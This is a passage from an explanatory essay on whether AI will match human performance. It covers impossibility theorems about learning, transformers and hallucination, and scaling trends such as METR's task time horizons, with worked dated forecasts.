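One obstacle to repairing the proof is the need to define human-like behaviour mathematically. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it significant that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, since a program must be able to sample from it quickly. But this restriction still permits distributions in which people mostly produce ungrammatical strings of symbols. A repaired proof would have to exclude these while keeping enough hard distributions for the reduction to work.

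Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow instructions. If they can carry out any algorithm, some of their behaviour might be as hard to learn as the output of any program. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since their working memory is limited. They often use pencil and paper for long calculations, and learning becomes easier if the training examples include what they write down. Most of the algorithms people carry out may also be well known, and a system could learn those from existing computer code.

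Leaving out information can make a problem unlearnable. Suppose the training data includes messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret list of random digits used only once, but not the pad itself. No machine could learn to predict the next encrypted message, but neither could a person given only the same data, so this would reveal little about how machines compare with people. Guerzhoy says a repaired proof should be about a learning problem that is interesting in its own right.

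The repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning method find some patterns more easily than others. Without such preferences, examples don't help a learner predict the correct behaviour in new situations. Suppose there are 1,024 situations, each with two possible behaviours, and a learner has seen the correct behaviour in 500 of them. There are 2^524 ways to assign behaviours to the other 524, and for any one unseen situation, half of these assignments give each behaviour. Averaged over all the assignments, no method does better than a coin toss on the unseen situations.

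A method that tries simple rules about brightness first will do much better if the answer depends on brightness, and may do badly otherwise. Convolutional neural networks also have a built-in preference, since they look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. Guerzhoy says researchers believe this is one reason they learn so well from photographs. Perhaps nobody will ever find a preference that works as well for human behaviour, but that would not prove that none exists.

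The Dutch language and literature website Neerlandistiek (2024) published a description of one of van Rooij's talks that states the theorem more cautiously than the paper's abstract does. According to the description, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a type of network. But this version still refers to human cognition, so it has the same problem with D.

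Children provide some evidence that suitable preferences are possible. They learn to speak much like the people around them from a limited number of examples, with brains that evolution has already shaped. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child is a physical system that learns human-like behaviour in a few years. This does not show that engineers can discover what makes this learning possible. Children also learn by acting on the world and getting responses, not just from a list of examples.

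In *Taxonomizing Arguments*, Guerzhoy makes a related argument about evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If P ≠ NP made producing such organisms intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing that such an event happened.

His argument works against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It is weaker against the narrower claim about AI-by-Learning, because evolution did not have to reproduce an existing pattern of behaviour from samples. Evolution produced human behaviour, but any other successful behaviour would have been just as good.

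### The restatement of 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly a warning to psychologists. They write that the sun will die before anyone creates artificial general intelligence through machine learning. The article does not discuss the objection that D is arbitrary. In a news item from Radboud University, where van Rooij works, she says that researchers cannot treat AI as "a cheat code" because good science is slow.

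Even if Guerzhoy is wrong about D, NP-hardness is not enough to support the comparison with the sun. The sun has about five billion years left, in which a machine doing 10^18 steps a second could complete about 1.6 × 10^35 steps. If learning takes 2^n steps, the machine runs out of time when n is about 117. If it takes 2^√n steps, this happens only when n is about 13,700. Both running times eventually exceed every fixed power of n, so a proof of intractability does not show which one applies. The theorem also gives no value of n for the situations that people face, and calculating how many years the search would take requires both the growth rate and n.

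### Evidence from predicting people's choices

Researchers can test how well a trained system reproduces human behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments, and described it in *Nature* in 2025. Binz told *The New York Times* (2025) that Centaur predicted the behaviour of human players better than that of artificial ones. He took this as a sign that it had learned something important about human cognition.

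Other scientists disagreed about how much the model had achieved. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, called it the first model able to do all these types of tasks "just like a human subject". The computer scientist Ilia Sucholutsky said it did significantly better than classical cognitive models, but Olivia Guest, who co-wrote the Ingenia paper, was less impressed.

Centaur's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that systems trained on human data cannot approximate human behaviour even slightly better than chance. They are much weaker evidence that such systems can approximate human behaviour in general. Participants in psychology experiments often choose from a short list of options, while someone comforting a friend or running a meeting has far more possible responses, so a model that predicts behaviour well in experiments could still predict it badly in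 these situations.

Van Rooij and Guest make a similar distinction in their 2026 article, arguing that performance on a laboratory task differs from a general capacity such as reasoning or communication. They also argue that accurate predictions do not explain behaviour. People used tables to predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity caused them.

This is a good objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. It matters less for a forecast about whether machines will behave like people, since a model can predict behaviour accurately without explaining it. But Centaur might predict poorly in experiments unlike those it was built from. Researchers could check this by comparing its predictions for new kinds of experiment with those of people who know the participants' culture.

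The paper's prediction that AI systems will look different from people under strict testing can also be checked this way. Finding such differences would be evidence against a forecast of human-like AI, whether or not the Ingenia Theorem was correct. But it would not show that the differences must persist, because a later system might pass the tests that an earlier one failed.

### Human-like behaviour and human-level results

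Van Rooij and colleagues write "human(-like or -level)" throughout and apply their conclusion to both kinds of behaviour. But their formal definition covers only human-like behaviour, since a program succeeds when it does something that a person might do. A person who hears 200 random digits once will almost certainly fail to repeat them. A program that repeats all 200 correctly is better than human-level, but it may count as a failure under the definition of AI-by-Learning because people do not behave that way.

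The definition also limits what a system can learn from. Ingenia can use any learning method, but the only information about D comes from examples of human behaviour. Many engineers also give their systems feedback on whether an answer is right. For example, a system that writes software can run its code against tests, and one that writes formal proofs can have a program check each step. This feedback can lead a system to solutions that no person has written. A forecast that AI will fix software faults as reliably as a stated group of programmers is about how many repairs work, so the system can fulfil it without writing the code that a person would have written.

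## Theorems about particular kinds of neural network

The Ingenia theorem was meant to cover every possible learning method. Other theorems cover only one kind of machine, which makes them easier to apply, because engineers can compare the mathematical description with the machine. A neural network is a long series of sums and comparisons, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by) can check each step. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of theorems about the limits of AI and finds that some are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. Such assumptions are easier to find when the machine is fully specified. A forecaster who relies on one of these theorems still has to assume that people will keep building that kind of machine and using it as the theorem assumes.

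### The perceptron and exclusive-or

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early neural network called the perceptron. It is built from threshold units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved several limits on these machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

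The best-known limit is about exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it only if all four of these inequalities held:

- For inputs 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so w₁ > θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ > θ.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

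Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last inequality. No amount of training or computing power can therefore find weights and a threshold that satisfy all the inequalities.

Two more units are enough to solve the problem. These are called hidden units because they come between the inputs and the output.

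| Inputs | A: is the sum above 0.5? | B: is the sum above 1.5? | Output: is A − B above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same method works for computing parity, which is whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd. One hidden unit detects whether there is at least one 1, the next whether there are at least two, and so on up to n. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. In this network, each hidden unit is connected to every input. Minsky and Papert studied networks whose units are each connected to only a small part of a picture, and proved that such networks cannot compute parity for large pictures.

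They also studied whether a figure is a single connected object. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but that only a very large one can tell whether a figure is connected. People also have trouble seeing this at a glance, as the book's cover was designed to show, but they can find out by tracing a tangled line with a finger, which takes many steps in sequence.

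Many readers of *Perceptrons* concluded that neural networks had no future. According to Papert, the book showed "something much less than this". Its proofs were about a particular class of networks, and he conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested this class was central to the whole approach. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that larger networks of threshold units can compute every logical function, but researchers lacked a good way to train them. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, Minsky and Papert wrote that they believed networks with hidden layers could do little more than simple perceptrons, but they had no proof of this.

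Neural network research shrank during the 1970s. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the pessimistic reading of the proofs largely to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules. By 1986 researchers had trained a network with hidden units to compute exclusive-or. The training took 2,232 repetitions, which Papert called slow and laborious.

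In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, would fail to scale up. Today's language models are very large networks trained this way, so the prediction was wrong, though the proof about exclusive-or is still correct.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time. One pass through all the layers produces one new token.

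In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits in which each gate counts how many of its input bits are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number, much as a threshold unit does. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the number of layers must stay constant. Parity is in TC⁰ because the method above always uses two layers.

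The proof assumes log precision, meaning that the transformer stores each number in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This is enough to identify any position in the input, which takes about 20 bits for a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a few layers of threshold gates can do all the arithmetic in one layer of such a transformer. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the circuit that simulates all of it does too.

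Tracking the ball in a shell game probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose there are five cups with a ball under cup 2, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3. The ball moves from 2 to 5 to 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 3. Following n swaps this way takes n steps in sequence. A quicker method combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. It handles 64 swaps in six rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers in a transformer is fixed.

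Nobody has proved that a fixed number of layers is too few. The claim depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that includes the shell game. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

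Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even if the conjecture is true, the result applies to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. Suppose a transformer has 60 layers and needs three for each round of combining swaps. It can complete 20 rounds, which is enough for 2^20 swaps, or about a million. The theorem would therefore not prevent it from playing a shell game of any length that a person would watch.

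### Writing down intermediate steps

Merrill and Sabharwal also warned that their result does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Current reasoning models do this when they write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens, before answering. In the shell game, a model could write down the ball's position after every swap, so each new token would require only one simple update.

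Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps an idealised transformer given an input of length n:

| Number of intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, including the shell game |
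| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result by a different method. Both results count against Sikka and Sikka's intuition that long chains of reasoning do not help models escape the limit on computing time. Each extra token adds another pass through the model, so the total computation grows with the length of the chain. But a chain of reasonable length still does not help with a task that takes exponential time, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

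### Whether trained models fail where the theorems predict

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) pointed out that theorists had not examined these limits in models trained on ordinary language. Researchers have since tested several of the predictions.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the chain of thought from reasoning models with publicly available weights. On a task similar to the shell game, the models fell back to a baseline score, as the theory predicts. On two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH-500, their accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This fall shows that the models depend on their chains of thought, but nobody knows how well a single pass could do on such problems. Developers trained these models to write out their reasoning, so a model trained to answer at once might lose less accuracy.

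*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test in which a model must track changing values over as many as 64,000 updates. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when each variable received a value once, as in x = 4, and when later values replaced earlier ones. They did much worse on long sequences of updates such as x = x + 5, where the new value depends on the old one. Their scores fell almost to zero on the hardest problems, which involve copying or swapping variables.

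*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation for the successes. A transformer can look back over its whole input, so it can often find an answer without keeping track of anything. If a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, the model only has to find the last line that sets x. This does not work if that line is x = x + 5, because the answer also depends on the earlier value of x.

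But theorems about single passes do not explain all the failures. The StateBench paper proves that an idealised transformer can handle updates such as x = x + 5 in a single pass, so the poor scores on those problems must have another cause. A model that can write down every update should also be able to solve the hardest problems in principle, but it may still make mistakes. If it makes each update correctly 99.99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing 64,000 updates without a mistake is 0.9999^64000, or about 1 in 600. A person who made each update correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 updates without a mistake.

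The theorem covers only the transformer itself, so the limit may not matter to a forecast about a system that can use tools. A few lines of ordinary code can follow all these updates exactly, so a language model that can write and run code only needs to write the right program. A forecaster also has to specify which tools people can use, because they would do far better with pencil and paper, or with a computer, than in their heads.

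Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, checked seven theories of what transformers can do against experimental results. No theory explained all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy, but some predictions of difficulty also failed. Several theories assume that attention picks out a single position instead of averaging over many, and so predict that transformers will struggle to tell whether most of the digits in a string are 1s. Small transformers learned this task and succeeded on longer strings than they had seen in training. The proofs behind these theories are sound, but they apply to a simpler machine than the transformers people use.

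Engineers can also respond to a theorem by changing the machine. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do certain tasks at every length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the examples of following a chess game and working out what a program does. It describes hybrid models, which add layers that carry information forward from one token to the next and can in principle do these tasks. In the StateBench experiments, models with such layers learned most kinds of update well enough to handle much longer sequences than they had trained on, but they had only limited success with swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design that processes its input in parallel as much as a transformer does will have similar limits. If they are right, engineers will have to give up some training speed to avoid those limits.

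### Theorems that optimists use

Theorems can also make machines look more capable than they are. The universal approximation theorem shows that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, and Landgrebe and Smith criticise some optimists for citing it.

The reason is easy to see for a function of one input. To approximate x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, a network can use a staircase with 50 levels, at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. This takes 49 threshold units, each raising the output by 0.02 when x passes a certain point.

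The same kind of construction can become enormous with more inputs. A network can compute any yes-or-no function by having one hidden unit for every combination of inputs whose answer is yes. For the parity of 20 inputs, this takes 2^19 (524,288) hidden units, while the counting method described earlier needs only 20. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists but does not identify the smallest one.

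Training may not find a suitable network even if a small one exists. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on parity, which is in TC⁰, but the transformers could not fit even their training examples. The researchers think the obstacle is training, not what a transformer can represent. In their explanation, predictions that a task is easy often fail because such predictions tend to rely on networks a theorist designed by hand, which training is not guaranteed to find.

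The same problem arises with Turing-completeness. Kolaitis and Sengupta list several proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they can write as many intermediate tokens as they need. If human thinking is computable, it follows that some transformer could carry it out. The proofs don't show what its weights would be, what data could produce them, or whether it would finish within a human lifetime. Real transformers also have a limited context window, which is the amount of text they can take into account at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. A 1980s home computer with unlimited extra memory would also be Turing-complete, but that would not be a reason to expect it to translate novels.

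### Proofs that language models must state falsehoods

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Some researchers claim to have proved that such errors are unavoidable.

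Xu and colleagues made this claim in 2024, using an argument much like Turing's proof about the program that prints "#". They define correctness by a function that assigns an answer to every question, and count any different answer as a hallucination. Given a list of all possible language models and a list of all possible questions, one can choose a function whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's, whose answer to the second question differs from those of the first two models, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

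This proves that no model is right under every possible definition of correctness. But the proof chooses a definition that makes the models wrong, so it doesn't show that they must be wrong about real facts, such as those about chemistry or birthdays. The proof also doesn't distinguish machines from people. A person with a fixed answer to each question could be added to the list of models, and the same reasoning would make that person wrong infinitely often.

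Being wrong infinitely often can also be harmless. A model that failed on every question longer than a million characters, and on no others, would be wrong infinitely often, but hardly anyone asks such questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. This is another existence result, and it does not show that anyone can collect the data.

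Kalai and colleagues instead derive a minimum error rate for a base model, which is a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, where it learns to imitate a large body of text. They divide plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones.

They show that a base model can be used to judge whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives it a high enough probability. They test it on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. If it misjudges a fraction m of them, then the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text is at least

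2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements it treats as valid and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training usually makes δ small. If m is 10 per cent, there are 364 errors for every valid statement, and δ is close to zero, the model produces errors at least 19.7 per cent of the time.

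Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) related the error rate on such facts to the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many more that never appear. Turing devised this method of estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound in the 2025 paper subtracts some correction terms, which bring it to about 18 per cent with 100 million training examples and no miscalibration.

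Kalai and Vempala found no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. The bound also does not apply to every language model. A system that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the system is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

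They think hallucinations persist after later training partly because of how researchers score models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the answer has a more than 90 per cent chance of being right.

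People make such errors too. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in written exams. Few adults could give the birthday of a stranger mentioned once in an obituary. A proof that a model's error rate is above zero, or even above 18 per cent, does not show that the model is worse than people, because people's error rate could be higher.

Counting errors alone can also be misleading. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a person answers ten, gets nine right and declines the rest, while a model answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The person has made one error and the model 20. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the model scores 80 and the person 9. If each wrong answer instead deducts 9 points, the person scores 0 and the model −100. A forecast that models will match people at answering questions therefore has to include the penalty for a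 wrong answer.

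## Measured scaling and the crossing of human performance

Forecasters estimate the error rates of people and future machines from measurements. They usually measure several systems, fit a curve to the results, measure people on the same task, and find where the curve reaches the human baseline.

Suppose three systems built with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power get 40, 20 and 10 per cent of questions wrong. Each tenfold increase halves the error rate, so a forecaster who extends the pattern expects 5 per cent at 1,000 units. If people also get 5 per cent wrong, the forecaster expects computers to match them at that point. To give a date, the forecaster must also estimate when somebody will use that much computing power.

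The result can depend heavily on the type of curve. Suppose the second and third systems had got 20.5 and 11 per cent wrong. A curve that levels off at about 2 per cent would then fit all three results exactly. If people get only 1.5 per cent wrong, the original curve eventually reaches their level but the new one never does, although the two sets of measurements differ by at most one percentage point.

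### Chess, Go and Hex

Around 1980 Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess computer Belle, ran matches between versions of it that looked ahead to different depths. An extra ply (one move by one side) added roughly 200 Elo points, though the gains shrank at greater depths. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76 per cent.

An extra ply takes about six times as much computing, so this relation gives a rough forecast. In 1983 Belle had a rating of about 2250 and examined about 160,000 positions a second. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. That is 1,250 times as many, enough for about four more plies. At 200 points per ply, Deep Blue should have been rated about 3050, but its score against Kasparov, who was rated about 2800, suggests a rating nearer 2850. Extending Thompson's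 early gains in a straight line would have put the crossing about four years too early. This is only a rough check, because the match lasted six games and the ratings come from two different lists.

In Go, a new method let computers beat top players earlier than expected. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* in 2014 that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo, which combined search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Coulom's guess was reasonable for programs like his own, but a trend fitted to one kind of program is little help in predicting when somebody will invent a better kind.

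Within a single method, playing strength can increase very regularly with computing power. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained copies of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, on the board game Hex. An agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three.

If this held exactly, each doubling of computing power would double the odds of winning and add about 120 Elo points (400 × log₁₀ 2). Ten times the computing power would give odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance of winning. To match a human player rated 300 points higher, an agent would need about 5.6 times the computing power (10^(300/400)). The human's rating would have to come from games, because the formula covers only agents.

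Jones could also use experiments on small boards to predict the computing power needed on larger ones, which is far greater. He wondered whether this regularity was specific to Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar power laws for Connect Four and Pentago.

### Prediction error in language models

Researchers found comparable trends in language models. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss fell as a power of model size, data and computing power. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so doubling computing power cut the loss by about 3.4 per cent.

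Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The formula implied that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data. It gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla needed about the same computing power to train and did better on most tests.

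A loss of 1.94 instead of 1.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 6 per cent higher on average. This figure alone is not enough to predict how many more exam questions the model will answer, or how many a person would. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token in ordinary text than even quite small language models. Machines had therefore passed people on the measure that scaling laws describe while still far behind them at most useful work.

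A forecaster must decide which people to measure on a test of useful work. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced the multiple-choice test MMLU covering 57 subjects, reported that crowdworkers scored 34.5 per cent and estimated that specialists would score about 89.8 per cent. The language model Chinchilla scored about 67.5 per cent, which was human-level compared with the crowdworkers but well below the estimate for specialists.

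### Time horizons

Models also quickly become too capable for the tests used to measure them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers then write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones, so there is no long trend to extend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as a common scale. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

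Kwa and colleagues work at METR, which has kept the measurements up to date. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. For each AI model it then fits a curve of the form

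p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. When t = h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The number b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

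Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

### Three dates from one table

METR (2026) published revised estimates in January, based on 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had the longest horizon in the table, at 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the number of doublings still needed was

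log₂(10,020/320) ≈ 4.97.

The table also gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the fitted trend began.

| Trend fitted to models since | Days per doubling | Days to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 | 440 | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 650 | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 | 976 | July 2028 |

Every figure comes from the same organisation and table, but the first and last dates are 17 months apart. The fitted curves cannot show whether the faster recent growth will last, so a forecaster has to judge that.

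The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With the middle doubling time, the lower limit moves the date from September 2027 to January 2028, and the upper limit moves it to April 2027. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Lowering the starting point by 20 per cent delays the date by about a third of a doubling time, or one to two months.

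Later models allow a partial check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results for a new set of tasks, released on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra 283 days after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. For that date, the three doubling times predict horizons of about 49, 24 and 14 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's reported horizon falls between the two faster predictions. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach 167 hours around April 2027.

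This supports the steeper trends, but the new set includes much longer tasks, so the figures before and after November are not strictly comparable. The slower trend had already misled a METR employee, who wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that growth from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The employee's January forecasts for the year soon felt much too conservative.

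The rate also depends on whether models write out their reasoning before answering. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models that had to answer without doing so had a horizon of only about three minutes, which had doubled about once a year since 2019. Much of the faster growth in METR's figures therefore seems to depend on intermediate steps and tools, which is consistent with the theorems about what a transformer can do in a single pass.

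Even a well-measured rate can change. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports the findings of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal work. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The explanations lead to different forecasts, because growth that depends on spending slows when spending stops rising, while AI systems might continue to speed up research.

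### Human times as a measure of difficulty

The long tasks matter most for today's models, but people's times on them are the least certain. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this left little evidence of the model's limits, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

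Leaving out failed attempts can also make the average time too low. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours, and two others give up after 20. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. Counting each failure as 20 hours raises it to about 11, and even this is probably too low, since the two who gave up had not finished.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis with several such changes. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same number moves the whole trend up or down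 without changing its slope.

A factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a crossing by 1.2 doublings, which is three and a half months at the fastest rate in METR's table and almost eight months at the slowest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the slope would be wrong too.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for them than going from 30-minute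 to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, that would be a poor guide to their progress on longer tasks.

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of their difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that nobody has a scale that measures AI capability in equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Without one, he says, it makes no sense to call a new model a big or small improvement, or to say AI is improving exponentially.

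His argument is stronger against general claims about the pace of progress than against a forecast that computers will match or pass human performance. Researchers don't need such a scale to check whether a system completes half of a stated set of month-long tasks. But the forecast depends on progress being regular on whatever scale the graph uses, and the evidence for that regularity comes from past models.

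### Success rates, cheating and changed tests

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for many purposes. If a project consists of ten tasks in a row and nobody checks the work, a system with a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each task completes the project about once in a thousand attempts. With an 80 per cent chance at each task, it completes the project about once in nine attempts.

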